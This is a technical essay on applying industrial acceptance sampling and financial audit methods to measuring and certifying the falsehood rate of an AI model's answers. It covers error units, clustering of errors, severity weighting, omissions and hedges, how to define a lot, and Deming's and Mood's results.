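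To estimate AP, the auditor would need past months in which careful fact-checking had found a falsehood rate above the limit. Suppose the complaint rate gave a warning in 7 of 10 such months. The estimated chance of missing the problem is then 30%, which would allow a sample of 110 answers if the control risk is 50%. But with only ten cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%, and at 65% the auditor needs 187 answers. If the maker replaces its model every few months, an estimate based on earlier models also might not hold for the current one.

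Inherent risk might be the easiest of the three to reduce, at least for some answers. An assistant that copies opening hours from a verified database has fewer chances to say something false than one that answers legal questions from memory. An auditor could set a lower inherent risk for the first assistant after confirming that the database is correct and that the assistant uses it. For open-ended questions, it is prudent to assume the maximum inherent risk.

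Until such evidence exists, CR and AP should stay at 100%, and the conclusion has to rest entirely on the sample of answers. If a sample of 25, an ordinary size for a test of controls, contained no false answers, the upper limit on the rate of false answers would be 11.3% at a 5% risk. The assistant could then be giving up to about 226,000 false answers a month, more than eleven times the number its maker declares.

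## What counts as one error, and how much it weighs

A conclusion based only on a sample of answers depends heavily on what the auditor counts. Bolts and invoices are already separate items, but the auditor has to decide how to divide text. If an answer about a film contains twenty statements and one is false, the auditor could record one bad answer out of one or one false statement out of twenty. A wrong release date and a wrong dose of a medicine also count as one false statement each, although few people would call them equally serious.

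### Claims, answers and conversations

The inspection standards leave the choice of unit open. ASQ allows the unit to be a single article, a pair, a length or an area, and it need not be the unit the customer buys. An auditor of text can choose a claim, an answer or a whole conversation as the unit.

A claim is the smallest unit a checker can judge. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to split GPT-4o's answers into "atomic facts", each with one piece of information, and then to search Wikipedia and Google for support. In one experiment, the average biography contained about 60 such facts after its first sentence.

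Nobody can say exactly how many claims a text contains, though. "The film came out on 12 May 1994" could count as one claim, or as two, one about the day and one about the year. If only the day is wrong, the sentence's error rate is 100% if it counts as one claim and 50% if it counts as two. A maker could lower its claim error rate by splitting sentences more finely, or by having the assistant add statements that are obviously true.

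Answers are easy to count, and they are what users read. The maker's declared 1% also refers to answers. But a long answer has more chances to go wrong than a short one, so an assistant that replies in one line will tend to look better than one that explains its answers.

Counting by conversation probably comes closest to measuring what the user takes away, since the assistant may correct an earlier mistake in a later answer. Conversations are also the slowest unit to check. If each conversation has five answers, and each answer independently has a 1% chance of being false, about 4.9% of conversations will contain a false answer.

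Whatever unit the auditor chooses, they have to use it for both the number of errors and the total. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives an example from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which produced responses judged harmful on 4 of 328 test prompts. Anthropic had sampled more than one response to at least some prompts, and in one of the four cases only about half of the responses were harmful. Users receive individual responses, but the published figures aren't enough to calculate what share of the responses was harmful.

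### Counting false answers or false claims

Z1.4 and ISO 2859 both offer two counts. The percentage of nonconforming items, used so far, counts an answer with three false statements once. The alternative, the number of nonconformities per 100 items, counts it three times. ISO pairs nonconforming items with the binomial distribution and nonconformities with the Poisson distribution. If the auditor expects λ false claims in the whole sample, the Poisson formula gives the probability of finding exactly d:

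$$P(d) = \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^d}{d!}$$

Suppose that every answer contains 20 claims and that each claim has a 1% chance of being false, independently of the others. All 20 are true with probability 0.99^20, or 81.8%, so 18.2% of answers contain at least one false claim. The assistant's maker could correctly report an error rate of 1% of claims, 18.2% of answers, or an average of 20 false claims per 100 answers. For the maker's declared rate of 1% of answers to hold, only about 1 claim in 2,000 could be false.

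The two counts can also improve at different rates. According to the Substack newsletter karozieminski, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 showed a 23% improvement over its predecessor for single claims but only 3% for whole answers, because the new model put more facts into each answer. For example, if the claim error rate falls from 1% to 0.77% while answers grow from 20 claims to 25, the share of answers with at least one false claim falls only from 18.2% to 17.6%, a drop of about 3%.

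No fixed factor converts the share of claims that are wrong into the share of answers that contain an error. In OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5% of the claims made by GPT-5 in its thinking mode were incorrect, and 4.8% of its answers had at least one major incorrect claim. In a later test the same model's figures were 1.1% and 7.3%, according to Aigazine. The chart's answers had about 7.5 claims each, so if errors were independent, a 4.5% error rate would put at least one error in 29% of answers. The 4.8% figure must be lower partly because it leaves out minor errors, and perhaps also because errors occur together in the same answers.

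The tables are less reliable when errors cluster. ASQ assumes that nonconformities occur randomly and independently, within and between items. Suppose an auditor applies the plan (1,250, 21) to false claims instead of false answers, and the assistant makes exactly 1 false claim per 100 answers. If the false claims are independent, the assistant fails about 0.9% of the time. If they come in groups of five, so that one answer in 500 contains five of them, it fails about 11% of the time, because five such answers exceed the limit. An assistant with twice the error rate would pass 44% of the time if its false claims were grouped this way, compared with 25% if they were independent. In this example, clustering makes the maker's risk of failing with a good assistant and the users' risk of getting a bad one both higher than the OC curve indicates.

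### Why claims in one answer are not separate draws

The simplest reason errors come in groups is that some questions are harder than others. An assistant that confuses two people with the same name may get the birthplace, career and prizes wrong in one biography, then write twenty others without errors.

An early error may also cause later ones. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then justified it with a false claim. When asked separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured the effect in small open models. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported when it followed an unsupported claim as when it followed a supported one. In a larger model, it was 1.71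 times as likely.

Zhao and colleagues found much less of this in GPT-4o. They made the first sentence of each biography false and let the model continue. The accuracy of the second sentence fell by only half a percentage point, and the remaining text was no worse than before. Accuracy did decline with length, from 94.5% of facts in 100-word biographies to 90.5% in those of about 500 words. They attribute this decline to the model running out of its most reliable knowledge and moving on to less certain details.

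An auditor doesn't need to settle this dispute, because hard questions alone are enough to make claims in the same answer resemble one another. Household surveys have the same difficulty with neighbours. The usual correction, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to the statistician Leslie Kish, is the design effect:

$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + (m-1)\,r$$

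Here m is the number of claims checked in each answer, and r is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variation that lies between answers rather than within them. It is 0 if finding one false claim in an answer doesn't change the probability that the other claims in it are false, and 1 if every answer is entirely true or entirely false. Dividing the number of claims by the design effect gives the number of independent claims that would be equally informative.

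For 500 answers of 20 claims each, with an r of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2, or 4.8, so the 10,000 claims give about as much precision as 2,080 independent ones. An auditor who treated all 10,000 as independent and found 1% of them false would report a margin of error of 0.2 percentage points, when the correct margin is more than 0.4.

Checking fewer claims in each answer loses less than one might expect:

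| Claims checked in each of 500 answers | Total checked | Design effect | Equivalent independent claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 1.0 | 500 |
| 5 | 2,500 | 1.8 | 1,389 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 2.8 | 1,786 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 4.8 | 2,083 |

Checking 20 claims per answer instead of 5 takes four times the work but yields only 50% more information. 500 answers can never provide more information than 2,500 independent claims, however long the answers are. It is better to check a few claims in many answers, as long as the auditor picks those claims at random. Checking only the first five would understate the error rate, because later claims tend to be wrong more often. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) found that when a question asked for several facts, models' accuracy fell by about 5% with each later position.

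The design effect corrects a margin of error but is only approximate in a pass-or-fail plan. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends the beta-binomial model instead, in which every answer has its own error rate. With 1% of claims false and r at 0.2, 7.3% of answers under this model contain at least one false claim, compared with 18.2% if claims were independent, and those answers contain 2.7 false claims on average. To rule out a claim error rate of 1% at a 5% risk, the auditor would need 15 faultless answers if claims were independent, 40 under the beta-binomial model, and 72 using the shortcut of multiplying 299 claims by the design effect.

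### How large the clustering is in practice

Several researchers have measured r in tests of language models, or published figures from which it can be calculated. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared standard errors with and without a correction for related questions. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Google's Gemini models, first treated 8,830 responses as independent, then reported that they were equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones. Żatuchin (2026), in *Who Gets Named*, asked chatbots to recommend estate agents and other professionals, and found that 2,400 responses were equivalent to 407 independent ones.

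| Source | What the items share | Items per group | r | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller, DROP test | A reading passage | 16 | 0.54 | 9.3 |
| Miller, RACE-H test | A reading passage | 3 | 0.09 | 1.2 |
| Miller, MGSM test | A maths problem, in ten languages | 10 | 0.28 | 3.5 |
| *The Granularity Gap* | A prompt | 25 | 0.17 | 5.2 |
| Żatuchin | A prompt | 20 | 0.26 | 5.9 |

The effect of clustering can be smaller. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compared research proposals in groups of six pairs, and accounting for the groups widened the confidence intervals by 11–27%.

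An r of 0.2 is thus ordinary for questions that share a passage or a prompt, but r may differ for claims within an answer. Chakrabarti's figures for one set of long answers imply an r of about 0.27 to 0.46, but this is on a log-odds scale and for small models that got between a quarter and almost two-thirds of their claims wrong. On the ordinary scale, r shrinks as errors become rare. If the largest model's answers varied just as much on the log-odds scale around an average error rate of 1%, r would be only about 0.03, and the design effect for 20 claims would be about 1.5 instead of the 4.8 given by an r of 0.2. An auditor should therefore estimate r from a pilot sample of the assistant's own answers rather than borrow it from someone else's test, although the sample would need to be large enough to contain a fair number of errors.

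The problem largely disappears if the auditor draws answers at random from all 2 million and counts each one as true or false, because the sample will rarely include two answers from the same conversation. This is a good reason to keep the answer as the unit for the verdict. The auditor can still publish the number of false claims per 100 answers alongside the verdict, with a corrected margin of error.

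### Critical, major and minor defects

All of these counts give a wrong dose the same weight as a wrong film date. Factories sort defects into classes by severity. The Department of Defense calls a defect critical if it is likely to endanger people who use or depend on the product, or to stop something like a ship or an aircraft from doing its job. A major defect is likely to cause failure or make the product materially less usable, and a minor one is not. An item takes the class of its worst defect, so a parachute with a torn canopy and a crooked label is a critical defective.

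*MIL-F-62564(AT)*, a US military specification for a splined metal part, sets an AQL of 1% for major defects, such as a wrong dimension that stops parts from being interchangeable, and 2.5% for minor ones. It lists no critical defects. The Department of Defense applies the switching rules to each class separately. An AI assistant could therefore be under tightened inspection for dangerous falsehoods and normal inspection for trivial ones.

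A wrong drug dose would clearly be critical under these definitions, and a wrong film date would usually be minor. The classes work well here because the auditor doesn't have to decide how many wrong film dates equal one wrong dose, and no number of correct film dates can make up for a wrong dose.

The natural rule is to allow no critical falsehoods in the sample. But even if 1,250 answers contain none, the true rate could still be as high as 0.24% at a 5% risk, or almost 4,800 dangerous answers a month. Counting critical errors separately keeps them from being hidden in an average, but finding them still takes many more checks or a sample aimed at the answers where they are likely to occur.

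### How auditors weigh an error in dollars

Financial auditors can select items by how much they matter, because every invoice has a monetary value. They first set the tolerable misstatement, the largest error in an account that would still leave the financial statements as a whole materially correct, allowing for errors elsewhere. A sample might miss an item whose error alone could exceed this amount, so auditors examine all such items and sample the rest.

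The auditor then projects the errors in the sample to the items it came from. In a PCAOB example, an auditor checks 50 items, every twentieth in a population of 1,000, and finds overstatements of $3,000. Multiplying by twenty gives a projected overstatement of $60,000. The auditor adds any errors from the items checked in full and compares the total with the tolerable misstatement. A projection just below the tolerable misstatement is not good enough, because the true error could easily be above it. For an account of $1 million with a tolerable misstatement of $50,000, the PCAOB considers a projection of $10,000 reassuring.

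Projection works for counts too. Six false answers among 1,250 would project to 9,600 among 2 million. The assistant's answers have no dollar amounts, which auditors also use to choose items in proportion to their size. The PCAOB lists this method as one of several acceptable kinds of random selection. In its usual form, monetary-unit sampling, the auditor treats every dollar as an item, picks dollars at a fixed interval from a random start, and examines the invoices that contain them.

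Suppose that six invoices total $8,000 and the auditor wants four selections. The interval is $2,000, and the random start happens to be dollar 1,300, so the auditor picks dollars 1,300, 3,300, 5,300 and 7,300:

| Invoice | Amount | Dollars it covers | Dollar picked | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $200 | 1–200 | none | 10% |
| B | $1,500 | 201–1,700 | 1,300 | 75% |
| C | $300 | 1,701–2,000 | none | 15% |
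| D | $3,000 | 2,001–5,000 | 3,300 | 100% |
| E | $600 | 5,001–5,600 | 5,300 | 30% |
| F | $2,400 | 5,601–8,000 | 7,300 | 100% |

If invoice E should have been $450, a quarter of its recorded amount is wrong. Its selected dollar represents the whole $2,000 interval, so the projected error is a quarter of $2,000, or $500. If invoice D is $90 too high, the auditor adds only $90, because an invoice larger than the interval is certain to be selected and represents only itself. The total projected error is $590.

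The method can easily miss understated amounts. An invoice recorded at $10 that should have been $10,000 would have only a 0.5% chance of selection here, because the auditor can select only by the recorded amount.

### What could replace the dollar

An auditor who measures items in dollars knows the size of every item before checking any, and a dollar means the same thing wherever it occurs. A substitute for the dollar would need both properties. Two plausible candidates are the number of readers an answer reaches and the harm it would do if they believed it.

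An auditor can weight an error by its number of readers, which is easy to count. This is sensible for a published article or a stored answer that a search engine shows to 100,000 people, and the auditor could examine the most widely read texts in full, as financial auditors do with large invoices. But most answers from an assistant have a single reader, so their errors would all weigh the same unless the auditor adds up the readers of every answer that makes the same false statement. Suppose an assistant gives the wrong release date for a popular film in 5,000 answers, and tells 5 people that the maximum dose of a painkiller is double the true one. Weighted by readers, the film error counts 1,000 times as much as the dose error, although the dose error should count for more.

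Weighting errors by the harm they would do if believed ranks these two correctly. A doubled dose can injure someone permanently, while a wrong film date may do little harm. But the auditor cannot know the harm before reading the answer, and it depends on who asked. A pharmacist would probably notice the wrong dose, and a lawyer working out whether a film is still in copyright could lose a case over the date.

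Weighting answers by topic is a workable compromise, since software can sort them before anyone checks them. Suppose that 20,000 of the 2 million answers concern medicines and get 50 points each, while all others get 1. Medicines then hold about a third of the 2.98 million points. An auditor who picks 300 points at random will check about 101 answers about medicines, compared with 3 in an ordinary random sample of the same size. If all 101 are sound, the auditor can rule out a falsehood rate of 3% for medicines at a 5% risk. Three sound answers would rule out only rates above 63%.

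The total in points is harder to interpret. If all 300 selected answers are sound, the auditor can conclude that false answers account for less than about 1% of the points, or 30,000. That could mean 600 false answers about medicines or 30,000 about films, which are equal only because each medicine answer counts for 50 points and each film answer for one. Everyone who reads a company's accounts gives a dollar of error the same value, but an AI's maker and a patients' group might never agree on how many wrong film dates are as serious as one wrong dose. The PCAOB also lets auditors project errors separately for each group of items. A truthfulness auditor would do well to use the points only to choose which answers to check, and then publish a falsehood rate for each topic.

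### Error scores in translation

Translators already score errors in text by severity. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework for judging translations, a reviewer marks each error, gives it a category and a severity, and adds up the penalty points.

The weights vary a good deal. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) gave a minor error 1 point and a major one 5, although the MQM standard recommended 10 for a major error at the time. The paper dropped the critical class because what counts as critical often depends on context, but gave 25 points to text that was not a translation at all. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) uses 1, 5 and 10 for minor, major and critical errors, and *LQM* (2026) uses 1, 5 and 25. *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (2025) follows a Japanese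 scale that gives 100 points to a critical error, meaning one that makes the translation unusable and could harm someone's health, finances or reputation.

If a wrong dose is a critical error and a wrong film date a minor one, one wrong dose therefore counts as much as 10 wrong film dates on one scale and 25 on another. The 2024 paper compared its weights of 1, 5 and 10 with alternatives by repeatedly drawing subsets of the data, and its weights produced the most stable rankings. Stable rankings are useful for comparing translation systems, but they don't show that a critical error does ten times the harm of a minor one.

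Length matters as well. Some research projects simply add the points for each segment of text, whereas the current MQM standard divides them by the number of words, according to *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems* (2026). *LQM* uses this formula, in which s is the weight of each error and L is the length in words:

$$\text{Score} = \max\left(0,\ 100\left(1 - \frac{\sum s}{L}\right)\right)$$

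A 200-word answer with one wrong dose would score 87.5, the same as an answer with 25 wrong film dates. Padding the answer to 1,000 words would raise the score to 97.5, though the dose would still be wrong. Dividing the penalty by length is fair to a translator, who cannot choose how long the source text is, but an assistant chooses the length of its own answers.

MQM users also have to decide what score is good enough. *Specification-Aware Machine Translation* leaves the threshold to the evaluators, who can consult recommended values for different kinds of work. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), a study of AI translations of the Greek physician Galen, compared two rules. One used only the score, and the other also failed any translation with a critical error. For one text, both rules rated 70% of Claude's translations as high passes and 30% as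 low passes. In another text the critical errors were heavily concentrated, with 86% of them in passages that the researchers excluded from part of their analysis. An average over the whole text can hide errors like these, so failing any text with a critical error is the better model for auditing drug doses.

### Omissions, hedges and claims nobody can check

Judging items as pass or fail assumes that each one is either sound or not. Suppose the assistant gives the correct maximum dose of paracetamol but doesn't mention that many cold remedies also contain it. Every claim is true, but a reader with a cold could still take too much. ASQ defines a nonconformity as a failure to meet a specification, and a defect as a failure to meet the needs of normal or foreseeable use. The missing warning is a defect, but it is a nonconformity only if a written specification requires the warning.

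Sampling the claims in an answer cannot reveal what the answer leaves out. The PCAOB makes the same point about accounts, where sampling the recorded sales cannot reveal a sale that nobody recorded. The auditor has to start from another source, such as shipping documents, and check whether each shipment appears in the accounts. For an answer about a medicine, the auditor could use the official patient leaflet to list the warnings that a safe answer requires, then check the answer for each one. This works where an accepted list exists. For a question about a politician's record, people would disagree about what a fair answer has to include, so it may be wiser to leave such omissions out of the falsehood rate and report them separately.

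Hedged claims are hard to score for a different reason. If the assistant says that a film "probably" came out in 1994 and the year was 1995, the claim may still have been a reasonable summary of weak evidence. Counting it as an error would punish honest doubt, but if hedged claims never counted as errors, a maker could escape every error by adding "probably". The auditor could instead judge hedged claims as a group. If 150 of 200 claims marked "probably" are correct, the assistant has used the word about right. If only 60 are correct, the word was misleading.

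Complete refusals are easier to handle, because a declaration can state their share separately. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports a factual test in which a small version of GPT-5 was wrong on 26% of the questions and the older model o4-mini on 75%, but the GPT-5 model declined to answer 52%.

Researchers differ on how to count claims that nobody can confirm or refute. Zhao and colleagues count a claim as an error if neither Wikipedia nor a Google search supports it. Chakrabarti drops claims on which the checker reaches no decision. This choice can affect the result more than the sample size does. Suppose that, of 1,000 claims, 940 are true, 10 are false and 50 are undecided. The error rate is 6% if the undecided claims count as errors, and about 1% if the auditor drops them or counts them as true. A maker who has declared a 1% error rate would pass or fail on that convention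 alone, so the auditor should choose the convention before drawing the sample and publish the number of undecided claims.

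## What counts as a lot

One assistant can have several falsehood rates, depending on which answers the auditor includes. In *On Probability As a Basis For Action*, the statistician W. Edwards Deming (1975) found the same problem with a blanket labelled "50 per cent wool". The label might describe that one blanket or the average over a month's production, and it doesn't rule out a blanket that is all wool at the bottom and something else at the top. Similarly, a maker that declares a falsehood rate of 1% tells users little unless it specifies which answers the rate covers.

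In manufacturing, lots usually come from despatch quantities such as a pallet or a truckload, according to Barnett (1991) in *The Validity of Sampling Theory ... A Response*. Sanden, which makes compressors for car air conditioning, counted one day's production from a supplier as a lot, as Puntel (1995) reports in *Sampling Plan for Incoming Material Inspection at Sanden*. An AI assistant sends out its answers one at a time, so the auditor has to decide which answers make up a lot, and should do so before drawing the sample. Otherwise the assistant's maker could argue afterwards that the false answers belonged to another lot.

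### Conditions from industry and finance

ISO 2859-1 assumes a continuing series of lots from one producer and one production process. If there are several producers or processes, ISO applies the standard to each separately. In the 2026 edition, the inspector decides whether to accept a lot by implicitly estimating, from a sample of the lot, the percentage of nonconforming items in the process. If two models produced the answers in a lot, the sample can still measure the lot's overall falsehood rate, but that rate may not describe either model.

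Under the PCAOB's conditions, the selection method should give every item in the population a chance of being selected, and ideally it should cover the entire period under audit. An auditor who draws the March sample on the 20th cannot select answers from the last eleven days. The conclusion then covers only the first part of the month, unless the auditor does further work on the rest.

The population must also contain the items the auditor is worried about. A sample of logged answers cannot reveal anything about answers the maker never stored or has since deleted, just as a sample of recorded sales cannot reveal unrecorded ones. Suppose the assistant gave 2 million answers in March but the logs hold only 1.8 million. If 1% of the logged answers and 5% of the missing ones are false, the true rate is 1.4%, but even a perfect check of every logged answer would find 1%. The auditor can detect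 the gap by comparing the logs with a count from another source, such as the number of requests the servers received, but this comparison cannot show which missing answers were false. If the gap is large and the maker cannot explain it, a certificate should cover only the logged answers.

### Four possible lots for AI-generated text

| Candidate lot | Can the auditor draw every item? | Did one process produce it? |
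|---|---|---|
| A month's answers | Yes, if the logs are complete | Only if nothing changed during the month |
| The answers of one model version with one system prompt | Yes, for the answers given so far | Mostly, if its tools and the mix of questions stay the same |
| The answers in one language or on one subject | Yes, once software has sorted them | Only if the model stayed the same too |
| A benchmark run | Yes, and the auditor can often check them all | Usually, but the questions did not come from ordinary users |

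A month's logs are the easiest lot to define, and they suit a maker that declares a monthly rate. They work less well if the maker changes the model partway through the month. Suppose that 0.5% of answers are false in the first half of March and 1.5% in the second half, after an update. The rate for March is the declared 1%, but users in April face 1.5%, or 30,000 false answers a month.

The sample may not reveal the change. Among 1,250 randomly chosen answers, the auditor would expect about 3 false ones from the first half and 9 from the second. Even with no change, 12 false answers would split at least that unevenly about 15% of the time. A much more reliable method is to get the dates of all changes from the maker and count the answers before and after each one separately.

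Limiting each lot to one model version and one system prompt (the standing instructions the maker places before every conversation) avoids this mixture and comes closest to ISO's single production process. But it can require many checks, because the number needed hardly depends on the size of the lot. A maker running twelve combinations of model and prompt at once would need twelve samples of 299, or 3,588 checks in all, to rule out a rate of 1% for each.

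Lots by language or subject cost more for the same reason, but they can reveal problems that a combined rate hides. Suppose that 2% of the answers are in Welsh and 10% of those are false, while the rate in all other languages is about 0.8%. The overall rate is then 1%. A random sample of 299 answers would contain about 6 in Welsh, far too few for a useful estimate of the Welsh rate. A separate lot makes sense here because the maker could withdraw the Welsh service and keep the others. An inspector accepts or rejects a lot as a whole, so each lot should cover something that can be accepted or withdrawn separately.

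If the auditor wants only one overall rate, the separate samples can be smaller. The PCAOB lets auditors divide a population into fairly homogeneous groups, sample each one, and add up the projected errors. This can reduce the total sample, but it doesn't give a precise result for every group.

A benchmark run counts as a lot in a narrow sense. If a tester puts 500 questions to the assistant and checks every answer, the tester knows the exact falsehood rate for that set. But nobody outside the test received those answers, and a second run may produce different ones because language models usually choose their words partly at random. The result describes ordinary use only if the questions are a random sample of what users ask, or if the tester can weight them to match.

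### A finite set and the process behind it

Puntel explains that a type A OC curve gives the probability of accepting an isolated lot, and a type B curve gives the probability of accepting lots from a process with a given rate of nonconforming items. The type B curve uses the binomial formula, while the type A curve uses the hypergeometric distribution, which accounts for how each item drawn changes the composition of the remaining lot.

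If a lot of 200 answers contains 2 false ones, it passes the plan (60, 0) only if both are among the 140 answers that the auditor doesn't check. The probability of this is 140/200 × 139/199, or 48.9%. If the 200 answers instead come from a process with a 1% falsehood rate, the number of false answers in the lot can vary, and the probability of passing is 54.7%. For a lot of 2 million answers, the two calculations give practically the same result.

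The distinction matters more for short runs of text. Bernburg and Klauenberg (2025), in *Plans for Acceptance Sampling by Attributes When Observations Are Destructive*, point out that ISO's plans for isolated lots judge the whole lot, including the sample, although the buyer may care only about the untested items. In one of their examples, a sample of 50 from a lot of 90 has no failures. If every possible number of bad items seemed equally likely beforehand, there is still a 44% chance that at least one of the other 40 is bad. Under the same assumption, an auditor who checks 50 of 90 AI-written reports and finds no errors would face the same risk.

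For large lots, the two curves have nearly the same values but mean different things. If the auditor checked all 20,000 answers that an assistant gave in March and found 200 false ones, the statement that 1% of them were false would carry no sampling risk. The process that produced them could still have a false-answer rate anywhere from about 0.87% to 1.15%, because the 20,000 answers are themselves a sample of what it might have produced. That range assumes that the process isn't changing.

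Deming called a study enumerative if its purpose is to decide what to do with the material examined, and analytic if its purpose is to decide what to do about the process that produced it. *Sample survey theory and methods* traces the distinction back to his work with Frederick Stephan in 1940. Testing a shipload of ore to set its price is enumerative, while comparing two varieties of wheat is analytic because the aim is to learn about future harvests. Deming distinguished the two by imagining that everything had been checked. A complete check would settle an enumerative question, apart from errors in the checking itself, but a complete check of last week's output would not settle a question about next week's.

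Suppose a hospital's contract lets it withhold part of the March fee if more than 1% of March's answers were false. Whether the rate exceeded 1% is an enumerative question, and a random sample of March's logs is enough to answer it with a stated risk of error. Certifying that the hospital can rely on the assistant in April requires an analytic study. According to Göb and colleagues, industrial inspection has a similar mismatch, because ISO 2859-1 targets the process behind the lots while the buyer has to decide about each lot.

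Deming said that nobody can compute the risk of a wrong decision in an analytic study. This seems too strong if it means that statistics is useless here, since an auditor can calculate the risk by assuming that conditions stay the same. His point was that no statistical method can justify that assumption. For example, an airline promised "thorough testing under all conditions" before its new aircraft entered service, and Deming asked how past tests could cover every condition the aircraft would meet. Afterward, he resolved to have the engineers specify the range of conditions before a test and to explain that the results would be valid only within that range.

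He also described a reasonable extrapolation. Two years of tests on a railway carrying iron ore pellets showed little correlation between a train's length and the average load of its cars. The result was useful for later years because the engineers and accountants were confident that the pattern would continue, although statistical theory could not have established this.

A certificate about future answers therefore needs to state both the sample result and the conditions it depends on, including the model version, the system prompt, the tools the assistant can use and the mix of questions during the audit. The maker should have to report any change to the model version, system prompt or tools, and the auditor needs some way to notice a change in the mix of questions.

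### Mood's theorem

In 1943 the statistician Alexander Mood showed that if every item in a lot fails independently at the same constant rate, the number of failures in a random sample is independent of the number in the rest of the lot. An auditor who already knows that rate therefore learns nothing about the unchecked items by checking a sample.

Barnett gives a short proof. Suppose that a lot of N answers contains X false ones, and that a sample of n contains r of them. Let p be the constant falsehood rate and q = 1 − p. The probability of X false answers in the lot is binomial. Multiplying it by the hypergeometric probability of r false answers in the sample gives

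$$C(N,X)\,p^X q^{N-X} \times \frac{C(n,r)\,C(N-n,\,X-r)}{C(N,X)}$$

The two C(N, X) terms cancel, and the rest separates into two factors:

$$\left[C(n,r)\,p^r q^{n-r}\right] \times \left[C(N-n,\,X-r)\,p^{X-r} q^{(N-n)-(X-r)}\right]$$

The joint probability is the binomial probability of r false answers in the sample times the binomial probability of X − r false answers in the remainder, so the two counts are independent.

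With a known rate of 1% and a sample of 299 from 2 million answers, the auditor would make these forecasts:

| False answers in the sample | Expected among the unchecked answers | Expected in the whole lot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19,997 | 19,997 |
| 3 | 19,997 | 20,000 |
| 10 | 19,997 | 20,007 |

The middle column never changes. The last column changes only because the auditor has counted the false answers in the sample.

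Wheeler (2014), in the comments on *The Truth About Acceptance Sampling, Part 1*, described a plant that made 72,000 pieces every half hour and rejected all of them if any piece in a sample of six was bad. If the plant had a steady defect rate of 1%, it would reject about 6% of its half-hour lots by chance, and the rejected pieces would be no worse than the others.

A sample provides information about its lot. Barnett wrote his report to correct two authors who had concluded the opposite from Mood's theorem. Because the sample is part of the lot, the number of false answers in the sample is correlated with the number in the lot, although for 299 answers out of 2 million the correlation is only about 0.01. More important for a truthfulness audit, the auditor usually doesn't know p. The sample provides evidence about p, and p determines how many false answers to expect among the unchecked ones.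 Göb and colleagues use this reasoning to forecast the rest of a lot from a sample.

Suppose the auditor thinks the assistant's rate of false answers is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, so the expected rate is 3%. If the auditor checks 59 answers and finds none false, the probability of the 5% rate falls to about 8%, and the expected rate among the unchecked answers falls to 1.3%. This drop is compatible with Mood's theorem. But the forecast for April's answers changes as much as the forecast for the rest of March's, provided that the process stays the same.

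### What follows for a frozen model

Suppose the maker keeps the model, system prompt and tools fixed for a year, and users keep asking the same mix of questions. Some questions are harder than others, but a randomly chosen question has the same chance of a false answer each month. Mood's conditions then hold, though only approximately, because errors within one conversation tend to occur together.

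Dividing this assistant's answers into monthly lots serves no statistical purpose. If its rate of false answers is 1% and the auditor uses the plan (132, 3), the assistant will still fail in about 4% of months. Pooling the samples is better. One false answer in a single month's 132 checks is compatible with any rate from almost zero to about 4%. If the auditor finds 16 false answers in the year's 1,584 checks, the rate is probably between 0.6% and 1.6%.

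Further samples from a well-understood process add little. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (2017), a post on Michel Baudin's blog, gives the example of a supplier that has delivered a million parts with 3 defects. A new lot of 1,000 has a 99.6% chance of containing none. If the buyer inspects 260 parts and they are all good, the chance rises to 99.7%, and reaching 99.9% takes 760 inspections. At that stage, samples are mainly useful for detecting a change in the process.

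Deming argued that a firm with a stable process should inspect either everything or nothing. Let p be the fraction of items that are bad, k₁ the cost of inspecting one item, and k₂ the cost of letting a bad one through. Leaving an item uninspected costs p × k₂ on average. Whichever option is cheaper for one item is cheaper for all of them, so the firm should inspect everything if p is greater than k₁/k₂, and nothing if it is smaller. Using a sample to decide what to do with the rest of the lot gives a cost between those of the two options.

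If a fact-checker costs $40 an hour and needs half an hour per answer, k₁ is $20. With a falsehood rate of 1%, checking every answer before release pays only if a false answer does more than $2,000 of damage on average. False answers about recipes are unlikely to do that much. Checking all 2 million answers would also cost $40 million a month. If an automated checker costs one cent per answer and catches every falsehood, the threshold falls to $1 and the monthly bill to $20,000. If it catches only half of them, the threshold is $2.

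Puntel points out that the rule requires the firm to know p accurately, which itself takes inspection, and to keep measuring it because it may change. Analysts can also get very different values of k₂ by including slightly different costs, and those who are unsure may overestimate it and end up inspecting everything. According to Baudin's blog, most of k₂ is damage to the company's reputation, which is hard to express as a number. With an AI system, the person who pays for checking also often doesn't suffer the damage. If a false answer costs its reader $3,000 and the maker $5, checking at $20 an answer is worthwhile for society, but the maker would lose money by doing it.

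Deming's rule is a poor argument against truthfulness audits, because an audit can supply the value of p that the rule needs. But his argument does count against passing March's output and failing April's when the same model answered the same kinds of questions in both months.

### When lots really differ

Sampling can separate good lots from bad ones only if some lots are better than others. Compare two assistants that both have an average falsehood rate of 1% over many months. One has a rate of 1% every month. The other has 0.5% in nine months out of ten, but 5.5% in the tenth because of a bad update. With the plan (132, 3), the results are very different:

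| | Steady assistant | Assistant with occasional bad updates |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate in accepted months | 1% | 0.5% |
| Average rate in rejected months | 1% | 5.3% |

For the second assistant, the plan rejects about 94% of the bad months and less than 1% of the good ones. Acceptance sampling works well in this situation. *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes* (Hald, 1978) explains that the designers of the classical plans set their risk limits to protect against outliers.

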